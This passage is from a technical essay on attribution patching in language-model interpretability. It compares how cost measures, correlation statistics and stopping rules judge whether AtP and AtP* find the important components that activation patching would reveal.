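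Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that a researcher's preferences may differ from the weights, and advise looking at the full curves. The 1/K weights are a reasonable choice for a benchmark whose readers want anything from one component to thousands. For someone who already knows K, the cost at that K is more useful than any average.

### Runs, seconds and reusable measurements

Recent studies of attribution patching have mostly used other measures. Wulff and Cangelosi report correlations, and Zhang and Wang report relative error, Kendall's tau and overlap. Zhang and colleagues' verification baseline is closest to the view that follow-up checks should be few, but it stops at a compute limit or an error target rather than when it has found the top K.

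They also measure compute in seconds. In one layer of Gemma-2-9B, exhaustive patching took 4 to 9 milliseconds per neuron, depending on the task. By this measure, AtP takes as long as patching 33 to 75 neurons, not four. If E is 33 instead of 4, the relative cost of finding the top ten in perfect order rises from 1.4 to 4.3. The difference hardly matters when finding the top 1,000.

Timings like these can also show whether a more accurate score is worth computing. On Qwen3-8B, Zhang and colleagues made 1,600 patched runs in 14 seconds, while 400 Hessian-vector products (the operation behind Zhang and Wang's correction) took 52 seconds. One product therefore took as long as about 15 patched runs. In GPT-2, someone looking for the top ten heads needed 15 fewer patched runs with the correction. If the same ratio held there, the correction would save no time even if one product were enough to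 correct every head. GPT-2 small also has only 144 heads, so a researcher could patch them all.

Zhang and colleagues also account for compute that a researcher spends once and uses many times. They write the total cost of analysing T prompts as

C(T, B) = C₀ + T · c(B),

where C₀ is the cost of calibration and other preparation, and c(B) is the cost per prompt with B verified components. In their experiments, preparation took between 384 and 1,050 seconds for each combination of model and task. Over 100 prompts, that adds roughly 4 to 10 seconds per prompt, but over 10,000 prompts it adds a tenth of a second or less. Kramár and colleagues' measure has no term for reuse of this kind, because none of their methods carries measurements over to a later analysis.

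In one experiment, Zhang and colleagues verified neurons of Gemma-2-9B in order of either AtP or AtP* score, using 30 prompts for each of three tasks. Verification in order of AtP* score, including the additional backward passes, took 33% to 109% longer than with plain AtP and lowered the relative error by at most 0.011 percentage points. At first sight, AtP* does not seem worth the extra time for neurons.

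But relative error is a poor way to detect the rare false negatives that AtP* is meant to prevent. The experiment averaged the error over 90 combinations of prompt and layer for each task. If AtP missed a neuron that made up 1% of the summed effects in one of those combinations, and AtP* found it, the average error would fall by only about 0.011 percentage points. The result makes it unlikely that AtP* regularly finds neurons of that size that AtP misses. A cost curve for each prompt could show whether AtP* finds one occasionally, which this result can't.

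### Knowing when to stop

Drawing the curve requires the true effect of every component, since otherwise nobody knows which K are the largest. A researcher whose model is too large to patch exhaustively therefore has to assume that a method that needs few follow-up checks on Pythia will also need few on that model.

The researcher also won't know when verification is complete. In the example with score ranks of 1, 3, 2 and 50, C(4) is 50 because the procedure continues until it reaches the fourth component. A real researcher would find three large effects in the first three runs and then 46 small ones. Many would stop long before the 50th run and miss the fourth component. Kramár and colleagues offer a statistical test that bounds how large a missed effect could be, but it takes further runs that C(K) doesn't include. The cost of verified recall is therefore useful for choosing a method in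 advance, but it doesn't measure how much of the top K a particular shortlist contains.

The measure also doesn't help someone who wants to use the scores without verification. It doesn't account for errors in the estimated size of effects, and Kramár and colleagues didn't assess how common false positives are, because verification removes them. They say that researchers who aren't worried about false positives may in some cases skip verification. Those researchers would keep every false positive on the shortlist. At a relative cost of 12.5 with K = 4, a shortlist that included all of the top four components would have 50 entries, 46 of them false positives.

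## Whether near-zero components inflate correlations

Suppose a researcher compares AtP with activation patching on 1,000 components, of which only ten matter. AtP could miss half of those ten and still have a correlation above 0.9. Leaving out the 990 near-zero components may not solve this problem. The calculations below show that near-zero components affect each statistic differently. They can give Spearman's correlation almost any value, but a high Pearson correlation often comes from one or two very large effects. In that case, leaving out the near-zero components can raise the correlation even further.

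### Three lists of 1,000 components

In List A, one component has an effect of 10, nine have effects of about 2 (from 1.996 to 2.004), and the other 990 have distinct effects spread evenly between 0 and 0.0001. AtP gives the five smallest of the nine a score of zero, which puts them below every other component. All its other scores are exactly right.

List B has the same effects. AtP gets the ten large ones right but shuffles the scores of the other 990 at random.

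In List C, four components have effects of 4, 5, 6 and 7, and AtP gives them scores of 7, 6, 5 and 4. The other 996 have effects and scores of exactly zero.

| Statistic | List A: five large effects missed | List B: near-zero scores shuffled | List C: four large effects reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pearson correlation | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| Spearman's rho | 0.97 | 0.03 | 1.00 |
| MAE | 0.010 | 0.00003 | 0.008 |
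| Relative error | 36% | 0.1% | 36% |
| Recall of the large effects | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| Checks needed to measure all the large effects | 1,000 | 10 | 4 |

Lists A and C have the same Pearson correlation and the same relative error, but AtP misses half of the important components in List A and none in List C. Spearman's rho is far higher for List A than for List B, although List B would be the better result for nearly every purpose. (The 0.03 is an average over random shuffles, and a single shuffle typically differs from it by about 0.03.)

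### What zeros do to Pearson correlation

The Pearson correlation can also be written as

r = (Σgᵢ Δᵢ − N ḡ Δ̄) / √[(Σgᵢ² − N ḡ²)(ΣΔᵢ² − N Δ̄²)].

Adding a component with a score and an effect of zero leaves all the sums unchanged and only raises N. Since NΔ̄² equals (ΣΔᵢ)²/N, it shrinks as N grows, and so do the other two terms that contain averages. With enough zeros they hardly matter, and the correlation approaches

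Σgᵢ Δᵢ / √(Σgᵢ² · ΣΔᵢ²),

which is the cosine similarity between scores and effects. It compares both with zero instead of with their averages.

A few near-zero components are enough to change the correlation, and thousands more make little difference. For the four large components of List C alone, the correlation is (116 − 121)/(126 − 121) = −1. Adding one zero raises it to 0.66, and adding ten raises it to 0.89. With all 996 zeros it is 0.92, and adding more can't raise it above 116/126, which also rounds to 0.92.

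The correlation of −1 shows that AtP puts the four large effects in exactly the wrong order. The correlation of 0.92 mostly shows that it can tell those four from the rest. Someone looking for important components would care more about the second result, so calling it inflated is a little unfair. It would be fair if AtP couldn't have got the zeros wrong, for example because those components had the same activation on both prompts.

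Zeros can also lower a Pearson correlation. Suppose three components have effects of 1, 2 and 3, and AtP underestimates each by 2, giving scores of −1, 0 and 1. The correlation among the three is 1. Adding 997 components whose effects and scores are both zero lowers it to 0.38, because no single straight line fits all the points.

Citation researchers have argued about the same property. They measure how similar two authors are by how often other papers cite them together, and most pairs of authors have many zeros in common. According to *The relation between Pearson's correlation coefficient r and Salton's cosine measure* (2009), Ahlgren, Jarneving and Rousseau objected to Pearson correlation in 2003 because more shared zeros should make two authors more similar but can lower their correlation. They suggested cosine similarity, which doesn't change when zeros are added. *Similarity Measures,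 Author Cocitation Analysis, and Information Theory* (2009) reports White's reply that the choice makes little difference in practice, and finds only minimal differences in its own data. In patching, Pearson correlation and cosine similarity are nearly the same whenever near-zero components greatly outnumber the others, so switching to cosine similarity wouldn't help with List A or List C.

### How one large effect hides several misses

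Near-zero components don't explain the high correlation in List A. The correlation is 0.92 over the whole list and 0.95 over the ten large effects alone.

The correlation is high because it depends on squares. The component with an effect of 10 contributes 100 to the summed squared effects, and the other nine contribute about 4 each, for a total of 136. The five that AtP misses make up 20 of the 136, or 15%. If AtP gives some components a score of zero and gets the rest right, then Σgᵢ Δᵢ and Σgᵢ² are both equal to the summed squares of the components it found. The cosine similarity then simplifies to

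√(1 − s),

where s is the missed components' share of the summed squared effects. For List A this is √(1 − 20/136) = 0.92.

A component with a tenth of the largest effect contributes at most 1% of the sum of squared effects, so if AtP misses it, the correlation falls by no more than about 0.005. If the ten large effects were all equal, missing five would lower the correlation to 0.71. The more unequal the important effects are, the more of them AtP can miss without much change in the correlation.

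Defenders of Pearson correlation can reply that it falls sharply when AtP misses the largest effect. The table compares three sets of misses in List A.

| Components that AtP scores as zero | Pearson | Spearman | Relative error | Top-ten recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five with effects of about 2 | 0.92 | 0.97 | 36% | 50% |
| Only the one with an effect of 10 | 0.51 | 0.99 | 36% | 90% |
| All nine with effects of about 2 | 0.86 | 0.95 | 64% | 10% |

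If AtP misses the largest effect, the Pearson correlation falls to 0.51, while Spearman's rho rises and the relative error stays the same. Pearson correlation is therefore the most informative of the three for a researcher who mainly wants to find the most important component. But the correlation is still 0.86 when AtP finds only one of the ten important components, so it is a poor choice for someone who wants to find all ten.

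Defenders can also point out that √(1 − s) is an upper limit on the cosine similarity, because any other error in the scores lowers it unless the error multiplies all the remaining scores by the same factor. When there are enough near-zero components for the correlation to be close to the cosine, a correlation of r therefore means that the components AtP scored at zero account for at most 1 − r² of the summed squared effects.

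For example, Pinier and colleagues report a correlation of 0.983 for the heads of Llama-3.1-70B, so the limit is about 3.4%. If the most important head accounts for half of the summed squares, AtP can't have missed it, but it could have missed a head with about a quarter of that effect.

### What near-zero components do to Spearman's rho and MAE

Spearman's rho compares ranks, so the difference between effects of 10 and 2 can count no more than the difference between 0.00002 and 0.00001. In Lists A and B, 99% of the components are near zero, so their order largely determines the result.

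If AtP separates important components from near-zero ones perfectly, ranks the important ones correctly and shuffles the rest, the average rho is about

3q(1 − q),

where q is the share of components that are important. With q = 0.01, this is the 0.03 of List B. Even if half of all components were important, rho would average only about 0.75 plus a small contribution from the correct order within the important half.

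Ranking the important half correctly adds q³ to the correlation, where q is the fraction of components that are important. Here q is 0.5, so the correct ranking adds 0.125 and brings the total to about 0.875. If ten of 1,000 components are important, q³ is one in a million.

Missing five of the ten important components lowers rho by 0.03 whether the near-zero components are in perfect order (from 1.00 to 0.97) or random order (from 0.03 to 0.00). That drop would be easy to overlook, because changing the near-zero components from perfect to random order lowers rho by 0.97.

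Whether real near-zero components resemble those in List A or List B depends on why their effects are small. If a component's activation hardly differs between the prompts, the linear approximation is usually good, because the error shrinks with the square of the change in activation, while the effect usually shrinks in proportion to the change. AtP may rank many such components correctly. If the activation changes a lot but its influences on the output cancel out, the error can be larger than the effect, and the ranking may be close to random. Rounding can also scramble the order of very small effects.

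Near-zero components also affect MAE. If List A had 9,990 of them instead of 990, all scored correctly, its MAE would fall from 0.010 to 0.001, and Spearman's rho would rise from 0.97 to 0.997. The Pearson correlation would stay at 0.92, and the relative error would hardly change. But if AtP had an error of 0.01 on each of the original 990, those errors would total 9.9, almost as much as the error from the five missed components. A method that removed only these small errors would nearly halve the MAE while still missing all five.

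### Correlations with many exact zeros

Statisticians have studied rank correlation for data with many exact zeros, which are common in insurance and weather records. Arends, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Rank-based concordance for zero-inflated data*, show that Spearman's rho can't reach 1 on such data unless it is corrected for ties. If both variables are non-negative and have shares p₁ and p₂ of zeros, its highest possible value is

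1 − max(p₁³, p₂³).

With 50% zeros the limit is 0.875, with 90% it is 0.27, and with 99% it is 0.03. The lowest possible value also moves towards zero. It is −0.0003 with 99% zeros in both variables, so the range from the worst possible scores to perfect ones is about 0.03 wide. *Kendall's tau estimator for bivariate zero-inflated count data* (2022) derives limits for Kendall's tau, and *Spearman's rho for zero-inflated count data* (2025) derives them for rho when the data are counts.

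A researcher could divide rho by its highest possible value, but this wouldn't reveal the reversed order in List C. Arends and colleagues split rho into a part that depends on which values are zero and parts that depend on the order of the rest. If scores and effects are zero for exactly the same components, their formula reduces to

ρ = 3q(1 − q) + q³ρ₊,

where ρ₊ is Spearman's rho among the non-zero components. In List C, q is 0.004, so q³ is less than one in ten million. Rho is 0.012 and so is its maximum, even though ρ₊ is −1. The usual correction for ties produces the 1.00 in the first table. The same scores can therefore have a rho of 0.01, 1.00 or −1, depending on how the researcher treats the zeros.

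The correction for ties helps with Lists A and B. If a researcher sets every score and effect below 0.001 to zero, rho falls from 0.97 to 0.71 for List A and rises from 0.03 to 1.00 for List B. The ten important components now have ranks of 991 to 1,000 and all the others share one rank, so rho mostly measures whether AtP puts each component in the right group. For List A, 0.71 is about the square root of the share of important components that AtP found. But the researcher has to choose a threshold, much as they have to choose k for top-k recall.

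Reporting ρ₊ separately would show the reversed order in List C. But Arends and colleagues estimate ρ₊ only from cases where both values are positive. In List A, this would leave out the five missed components, whose scores are zero, and ρ₊ would be 1. So a researcher would also have to report how many components have an effect but a score of zero.

### Published results on the same data

Zhang and Wang report the clearest published case of a correlation too high to be useful. They applied AtP and their second-order correction to sparse autoencoder features at two layers of GPT-2 small, using 50 indirect-object prompts. They kept about 2,500 features per layer, all with measured effects above 10⁻⁸ in magnitude.

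| Layer | MAE, AtP | MAE, corrected | Pearson, AtP | Pearson, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.000048 | 0.000009 | 0.9999 | 1.0000 |
| 9 | 0.000669 | 0.000097 | 0.9996 | 1.0000 |

The correction removed more than 80% of the absolute error, but the correlation was already so close to 1 that it could barely rise. The two statistics don't really conflict, because the share of variation that a straight line leaves unexplained, 1 − r², also fell sharply in layer 9, from about 0.0008 to at most 0.0001. Reporting 1 − r² would make such gains easier to see.

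AtP could have missed a feature even with a correlation of 0.9996. If one feature accounted for most of the summed squares, AtP could have given a score of zero to a second feature whose effect was nearly 3% as large. The results also can't show false positives among features with no measured effect, because Zhang and Wang left those features out.

In Pythia-410M on the indirect-object task, Zhang and Wang's one-step correction slightly improved rank correlation but worsened recovery of the top heads. Kendall's tau rose from 0.350 to 0.352, a net gain of roughly 70 correctly ordered pairs out of 73,536. NDCG for the top five heads fell from 1.00 to 0.70, which is consistent with a list that contains only three of the right five. A researcher who chose the scores with the higher tau would have lost two of the five most important heads.

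Tau was also a poor guide to how well plain AtP did on different models. On the same task, tau was much higher for Gemma-2-2B (0.650) than for Pythia-410M, but AtP missed one of the top five heads in Gemma-2-2B and none in Pythia-410M.

The scatter plot from Syed and colleagues shows that a correlation can be low despite many small effects. They compared attribution scores with patching effects for the connections between components and were surprised by an R squared of only 0.27. For one connection that lay far to the right of the rest, they moved the activation from the clean value to the contrasting one. The output score changed quickly at first and then more slowly, so the gradient at the start overestimated the effect.

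One such error can dominate a correlation. If AtP got all of List A right except for one component with an effect of 2, which it scored at 20, the Pearson correlation would be 0.64, even though AtP would still rank all ten important components at the top. Syed and colleagues' R squared is therefore weak evidence about how many important connections AtP would find.

They also report that the best-fitting line has a slope of 0.531, and suggest that AtP makes effects look twice as important as they are. But with a correlation of about 0.52, that slope means scores and effects varied by about the same amount overall. The slope is low because the points, possibly including that one connection, are scattered around the line, so it doesn't show that AtP generally doubles the effects.

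We can't tell from these cases how often the statistics disagree in practice, because most studies report only one or two of them. But the cases include disagreements in both directions. Pinier and colleagues found a high Pearson correlation but a Spearman's rho of only 0.60, which resembles a milder version of List B. The two correlations also differed on one of Nadaf's pairs of answers, but were close for Wulff and Cangelosi's robot models.

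### Correlation among large effects only

Computing the correlation only for components with large effects exposes the wrong order in List C, where the result is −1. But it raises List A's correlation from 0.92 to 0.95, which makes the misses there harder to notice.

If the researcher also leaves out the component with an effect of 10, the correlation among the remaining nine is 0.87, because AtP happens to miss the five smallest. If AtP had missed the five largest instead, the correlation would be −0.87. But the nine effects differ by less than half a percent, so the two sets of misses are equally serious in practice. The narrower the range of effects, the more the correlation depends on such trivial differences. Bland and Altman's flow meters showed a milder version of this.

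Small samples make this worse. With only four components, a random ordering has a 1 in 24 chance of giving a rank correlation of −1, so a researcher would need results from several prompt pairs before drawing any conclusion.

Selecting components by their measured effects also hides false positives. Suppose AtP got all of List A right but gave one near-zero component a score of 20. The correlation among the ten important components would be 1.00, even though AtP's top-ranked component has almost no effect. Over all 1,000 components, the correlation would be 0.50, so the full list is more informative here.

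Selecting by score instead hides false negatives. In the original List A, the ten highest-scoring components have a correlation of 1.00, because the five that AtP missed aren't among them. A researcher can include every component in the top ten by either measure. This lowers the correlation to about 0.1 in the example with the false positive, but the correlation for List A is still 0.93.

Measuring error on the large effects avoids the problem with a narrow range. Zhang and Wang's top-5 relative error divides by the range of all the effects, so it doesn't become unstable when the top five are nearly equal. But it would be zero for List A because the missed components rank sixth to tenth. The top-10 error would be 10%, so the choice of cutoff matters here too.

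### Results by effect size

A researcher can also group the components by effect size and report the error in each group. If the groups were above 5, 1 to 5, and below 1, List A would have no error in the highest and lowest groups, but the error in the middle group would be more than half of its summed effects. These figures show where AtP fails, which no single statistic for the whole list does.

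Zhang and Wang's reliability score flags components where AtP probably has a large relative error. In one test on Pythia-410M, the score's area under the ROC curve was 0.70. When Zhang and Wang split components into quartiles by measured effect size, the area was above 0.97 in the upper three quartiles for every model they tested. The two figures may not come from the same sample, but the second suggests that the score works much better for components with non-negligible effects. Relative error is hard to interpret in the lowest quartile, because dividing by an effect close to zero can turn a harmless error into a huge percentage.

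Quartiles are too coarse when effects are very uneven. The top quartile of List A contains 250 components, of which 240 have effects near zero. Bands such as ranks 1 to 10, 11 to 100 and 101 to 1,000 would separate the important components better. However, the top band would contain only 10 components, so one bad score could change its result substantially.

Grouping components into bands by measured effect can also create an apparent bias. Suppose AtP's errors were equally likely to be positive or negative, whatever the score. The components with the largest measured effects would still tend to be those whose effects exceeded their scores, so AtP would seem to underestimate the top band. If the bands were based on score instead, the positive and negative errors in each band would roughly cancel out, removing the apparent bias. A claim that AtP underestimates important components is therefore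 more convincing if it also holds for bands based on score. Bands based on the average of score and effect, the horizontal axis of Bland and Altman's plot, would reduce the bias but not remove it.

### Rank plots and logarithmic plots

A scatter plot can show a few false negatives that a correlation hides. Kramár and colleagues plotted each attention component's rank by patching effect against its rank by AtP score, for Pythia-12B on the prompt pair about cities. False negatives appear in the lower right of this plot because they rank near the top by effect but far down by score.

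They then coloured the queries and keys by how much patching them changed the head's attention. Patching many of the false negatives changed it a lot, which suggested that the gradient failed because the head's attention was already close to its maximum or minimum. This pattern, which they could not have seen from a correlation coefficient, supported the correction for queries and keys that they added to AtP.

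They made a similar plot for neurons and examined three of the worst false negatives that their additional backward passes had corrected. For two of them, the direct effect on the output was 5.35 and 12.2 times the total effect, so influences through later layers must have cancelled most of the direct effect. The third had no direct effect. The median ratio was 0.77 among components with a direct effect.

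In a rank plot of 1,000 components with linear axes, the top ten take up 1% of each axis, so a reader could easily overlook the five misses in List A. On logarithmic axes, the top ten take up a third of each axis. But List B would still look bad, because its 990 shuffled components would fill much of the plot even though their order doesn't matter. A rank plot also can't show whether the seventh-ranked component has a large or negligible effect.

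Plotting sizes on a logarithmic scale solves that last problem. Zhang and Wang drew three log-scale heatmaps of the 144 heads of GPT-2 small, one for measured effects, one for AtP scores and one for corrected scores. L4H11, which AtP ranks 27th instead of 7th, is among the brightest heads in the first heatmap, almost invisible in the second and partly visible again in the third. Readers have to compare the heatmaps by eye, so a scatter plot of scores against effects would make it easier to find other heads like L4H11.

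A logarithmic scale can't show zero, so the five missed components in List A would disappear from the plot unless the researcher put them on a separate line at the edge. Negative values need a separate colour or panel. The scale also exaggerates errors in near-zero components. An effect of 0.000001 with a score of 0.0001 lies as far from the diagonal as an effect of 0.1 with a score of 10. Some plotting programs offer a scale that is linear near zero and logarithmic further out, which can show zeros and negative values and make the smallest errors less prominent. The researcher has to choose where the scale changes, which amounts to deciding which effects are too small to matter.

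## Whether missing an important component is worse than a false alarm

A researcher who patches a shortlist of 256 neurons from a layer of 14,336 finds every false positive on it, and each one wastes one patched run. Any false negatives are among the other 14,080 neurons, and the only certain way to find them is to patch all of those too. Kramár and colleagues therefore consider false positives a minor problem and designed AtP* to reduce false negatives.

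False positives still matter to a researcher who can do only a fixed number of runs. Suppose the limit is 100 runs and an important component ranks 90th by score. If AtP overestimates 20 unimportant components enough to rank them above it, the important one falls to 110th and goes unchecked. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge this problem. To avoid it, their corrections have to raise the scores of missed components without raising most of the others.

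### Scores that nobody verifies

The argument also assumes that researchers verify their shortlists, and many don't. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* builds circuits directly from scores on 1,000 prompts per task. In its main analysis, each prompt's circuit is the top-scoring 10% of components, and the task's circuit contains the components that appear in at least half of the prompts' circuits. Its smallest model has 234 attention heads and MLP blocks, so verifying the top 10% would take only 23 runs per prompt, compared with about 23,000 for neurons.

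The study tests each circuit as a whole by setting all its activations to zero and comparing the loss of accuracy with the loss from zeroing a random set of the same size. A circuit of ten important heads and ten irrelevant ones could do well on this test, because removing the important ten is enough to ruin the model's answers.

Another common test keeps the circuit and replaces everything outside it with activations from the contrasting prompt. An irrelevant head inside the circuit usually does no harm, but a missing important head lowers the result. This test exposes false negatives more readily than false positives, the reverse of verifying a shortlist. *Failure by Interference* (2025), a study of errors in balancing parentheses, used a test of this kind. In preliminary trials, the researchers used edge attribution patching, which scores the connections between components. The resulting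 circuits accounted for too little of the model's performance, so the researchers patched attention heads directly. Missing connections would explain that shortfall better than superfluous ones would.

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* also gives a rough idea of how many false positives can remain in a circuit. It scored components with both RelP and EAP-IG, a version of edge attribution patching that averages gradients over several points between the two prompts. Of all the heads and MLP blocks in either method's circuit for a task, only 23% were in both. If the two circuits were the same size, they would share about 37% of their members. Compared with any reference list of that size, at least 31% of their members, averaged over the two circuits, would be false positives. The study didn't patch single components, so we can't tell from it which method produced more false positives.

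Researchers who build attribution graphs, which are networks of features linked by estimated influences, often check only part of the result. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) reports interventions on the 40 highest-weighted connections between layers in each graph. The estimated influence had the right sign nearly 100% of the time on average, and at least 95% of the time in every graph. The test is good evidence that few of the highest-weighted connections have the wrong sign, but it can't reveal an important connection with a low weight.

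Checks on groups are less informative about false positives, because a feature with no effect can remain in a group that passes. For example, the method in *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) keeps the 200 to 700 features that account for 95% of the estimated influence, merges similar ones, and tests the merged groups against matched random controls.

A false positive can do more damage when researchers use an attribution graph to change the model. *SCAN* (2026) describes a knowledge-editing method that first prunes the graph according to its scores. If an irrelevant neuron survives the pruning, editing it could alter facts nobody meant to change.

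### How saturation hides a component

AtP misses many important queries and keys because attention weights saturate. An attention head compares the query at one position with the keys at that position and earlier ones, and a function called softmax turns the results into weights that add up to 1. If a patch changes only one key, the weight on that key follows an S-shaped curve,

w = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ),

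where z measures how well the key matches the query compared with all the other keys. The slope of the curve is w(1 − w), which is close to zero when w is near 0 or 1.

In a made-up example, a head has z = 8 on the clean prompt and z = −2 on the contrasting one. Patching the key lowers its attention weight from 0.9997 to 0.12, a change of −0.88. If the output score rises by 0.5 for each unit of attention lost, the patching effect is 0.44. AtP multiplies the slope on the clean prompt, 0.000335, by the change in z, −10. This gives an estimated change in attention of −0.003 and an estimated effect of 0.002, about 260 times too small.

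The error would be far smaller if the two prompts swapped roles. AtP would then start at z = −2, where the slope is 0.105, and would estimate a change in attention of 1.05 when the true change is 0.88. AtP overestimates an effect when a steep slope later flattens, as in the outlying connection that Syed and colleagues examined, but a starting slope near zero can make its estimate of a large effect close to zero.

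AtP* avoids the problem by recomputing the attention weights. For a query, it combines the contrasting query with the clean keys, applies the softmax, and subtracts the clean weights. It then multiplies each change in weight by the gradient of the output score with respect to that weight. It uses a linear approximation only for the part of the network after the attention weights.

Each key can affect the weights at every later position, so recomputing all the weights for each key in turn would take time proportional to the cube of the prompt length. But patching one key doesn't change the proportions among the other weights. If the weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and a patch lowers the first to 0.2, the others become 0.48 and 0.32. AtP* therefore has to compute only the patched key's new weight, which makes the time proportional to the square of the prompt length. Correcting all the queries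 and keys takes less compute than two forward passes.

The next table applies several methods to the made-up head, including the second-order correction from Zhang and Wang.

| Method | Change in attention | Effect on output score |
|---|---|---|
| Activation patching | −0.880 | 0.440 |
| AtP | −0.003 | 0.002 |
| AtP with one-step correction | −0.020 | 0.010 |
| AtP with five-step correction | −0.950 | 0.475 |
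| AtP with recomputed attention | −0.880 | 0.440 |

The one-step correction hardly helps, because the curvature on the clean prompt is also close to zero. However, the correction is five times as large as the AtP score. Zhang and Wang treat a ratio of 0.3 as a warning, so they would at least know the score is unreliable. The five-step correction comes close but takes ten backward passes for each component. Recomputing the attention is exact here only because the example assumes the rest of the network is linear.

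Averaging gradients along the path between the two activations also helps with saturation. *Addressing the Reasoning Gap* (2026), another study of knowledge editing, uses EAP-IG for this reason.

Zhang and Wang argue that AtP* and similar methods correct the wrong part of the network. They compared the curvature of a neuron's own activation function with the curvature of the output score as that neuron changes. The output score's curvature was 2 to 66 times as large in the three models they compared, and the correlation between the two curvatures was 0.04. Correcting AtP with the neuron's own curvature produced errors above 750%.

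That experiment isn't a direct test of AtP*, though. It patched neurons before their activation function, while Kramár and colleagues patch them afterwards, where the neuron's own curvature no longer matters. For queries and keys, AtP* recomputes the softmax instead of approximating it from local curvature. Zhang and Wang left AtP* out of their main comparison because it scores components at a different level of detail. They are right that errors from later layers remain, but their results don't show how many false negatives AtP* leaves.

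### How opposite effects cancel

A component can affect the output directly, through the residual stream, and indirectly, through later layers that respond to what it writes there. If the direct and indirect effects have opposite signs and similar sizes, a small error in one can remove most of the estimated total effect. In this made-up example, AtP's estimate is correct for the direct effect and off by 10% for the indirect effect.

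| | True effect | AtP, indirect effect too strong | AtP, indirect effect too weak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Indirect | −0.90 | −0.99 | −0.81 |
| Total | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.19 |

If an error makes a component's score ten times too small, an equal error in the other direction would nearly double it. A researcher who checks components in order of score would reach this one too late in the first case and slightly too early in the second.

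Real neurons can be even more sensitive. One of Kramár and colleagues' false negatives had a direct effect 12.2 times its total effect. If those two effects had the same sign, overestimating the indirect effect by 9% would reduce the score to zero.

AtP* catches some of these cases with GradDrop, a method that runs additional backward passes. Each pass sets the gradient through a different layer's output to zero, so its estimate leaves out every indirect effect that runs through that layer. With L layers, the final score is the sum of the absolute values of the L estimates, divided by L − 1.

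Suppose the component in the table is in a 36-layer model such as Pythia-12B, and all of its indirect effect runs through one later layer. AtP's score is 0.01. Dropping that later layer gives an estimate of 1.00, dropping the component's own layer gives 0, and dropping each of the other 34 layers gives 0.01. These estimates sum to 1.34, and dividing by 35 gives a score of 0.038. This is almost four times the original score, so the component moves up the list, but its score is still well below the true effect of 0.10.

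In a model with 100 layers, the same calculation gives only 0.02. GradDrop may therefore help less in deeper models when the cancellation involves a single layer. Using the largest estimate instead of the average would avoid this, but it could inflate the scores of many unimportant components. Kramár and colleagues chose a method that should leave most scores nearly unchanged, and they think it will rarely more than triple a score unless there is a lot of cancellation.

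Their rank plots for Pythia-12B are part of their evidence for both corrections. Recomputing the attention removes many of the false negatives among queries and keys, and GradDrop adds a smaller improvement. The plots cover only one prompt pair, but in their experiments more generally, GradDrop either reduced the number of false negatives or left it unchanged.

### When to stop checking

Neither correction guarantees that the shortlist contains every important component, so a researcher still has to decide how far down the list to go. A simple rule is to check the next component as long as

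p · L > c,

where p is the chance that it is important, L is now the loss from missing an important component, and c is the cost of a check. "Important" has to mean something definite, such as a patching effect above 0.1. The next table gives made-up chances for 10,000 components, 28 of which are important.

| Rank by score | Important components | Chance that each is important | Precision down to this point | Recall down to this point |
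|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–20 | 12 | 60% | 60% | 43% |
| 21–100 | 8 | 10% | 20% | 71% |
| 101–500 | 4 | 1% | 4.8% | 86% |
| 501–2,000 | 3 | 0.2% | 1.4% | 96% |
| 2,001–10,000 | 1 | 0.0125% | 0.3% | 100% |

If missing an important component is as bad as wasting 200 checks, the researcher should continue while p is above 1/200, or 0.5%, and stop after rank 500. If it is as bad as wasting 50 checks, the threshold is 2% and the researcher should stop after rank 100. If it is as bad as wasting 10,000 checks, patching everything is worthwhile.

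Researchers should often check far down the ranking. Even at 9 milliseconds per neuron, the slowest patching speed that Zhang and colleagues measured on Gemma-2-9B, 200 checks take less than two seconds. A researcher willing to spend a minute to avoid missing one important neuron would have a threshold of about 0.015% and, given the chances in the table, would stop after rank 2,000. But if effects are averaged over 100 prompts, each check takes 100 runs. The same minute allows only about 67 checks, so the threshold rises to 1.5% and the researcher would stop after rank 100.

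Nobody knows p in advance. A researcher who has found four important components in the last 400 checks could estimate p at 1%. If the last n checks found none, a rough 95% upper limit on p is 3/n, so concluding that p is below 0.5% would take 600 unsuccessful checks in a row.

This reasoning assumes that the next components resemble the ones before them. Saturation and cancellation can put an important component almost anywhere on the list, so a long run of unimportant components is weaker evidence than it seems. Solving this problem by sampling from the whole list would take a lot of compute. The 64 neurons that Zhang and colleagues sample in each layer are enough to estimate a typical error, but they have only a 0.45% chance of including a particular false negative.

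The rule changes if the researcher won't verify the components. Including one in a circuit is then worthwhile only if

p · L > (1 − p) · F,

where F is the loss from including an unimportant component. If a miss and a false positive are equally bad, p has to be above 50%, so only the first 20 components qualify. If a miss is 20 times as bad, the threshold falls to 4.8% and the first 100 qualify, although 80 of them are unimportant.

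Precision matters more than recall when a false positive is worse than a miss, for example because the researcher plans to edit every neuron on the list. If a false positive is three times as bad as a miss, a component qualifies only if p is above 75%, and none do on their scores alone. The researcher should therefore verify the first 20 before editing any of them. This removes the false positives, and whether to check further again depends on how much compute a run takes and how bad a miss is.

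### Putting a limit on what was missed

Kramár and colleagues propose patching many of the remaining components on the list together, rather than one at a time, and calculating an upper limit on the largest effect among them.

1. Set aside the components with the highest AtP* scores (the top 1,024 in their experiments).
2. Patch random sets of the remaining components, as in Subsampling, with the same small selection probability for each component.
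3. For each component, calculate the difference d between the average change in the output score with it and without it, which estimates its own effect.
4. Choose a possible limit θ and test, for each component, whether the data rule out an effect of magnitude θ or more.
5. Find the smallest θ that the data rule out for every component.

The test in the fourth step is a one-sided Welch t-test, which compares two averages without assuming that the two groups have the same variance. Its statistic is

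t = (θ − |d|) / √(s₊²/n₊ + s₋²/n₋),

where n₊ and n₋ are the numbers of runs with and without the component, and s₊ and s₋ are the standard deviations of the changes in those runs. Researchers usually use such a test to reject the hypothesis that there is no effect. Here they try to reject the hypothesis that there is a large one, and a high t is evidence against it.

In a made-up example with 10,000 runs and a selection probability of 3%, about 300 runs include a given component and 9,700 don't. If both standard deviations are 0.5 and d is 0.02, the denominator is 0.029. The upper limit on this component's effect is then 0.06 at 90% confidence, 0.09 at 99% and 0.11 at 99.9%. The limit for the whole set is the highest of the individual limits.

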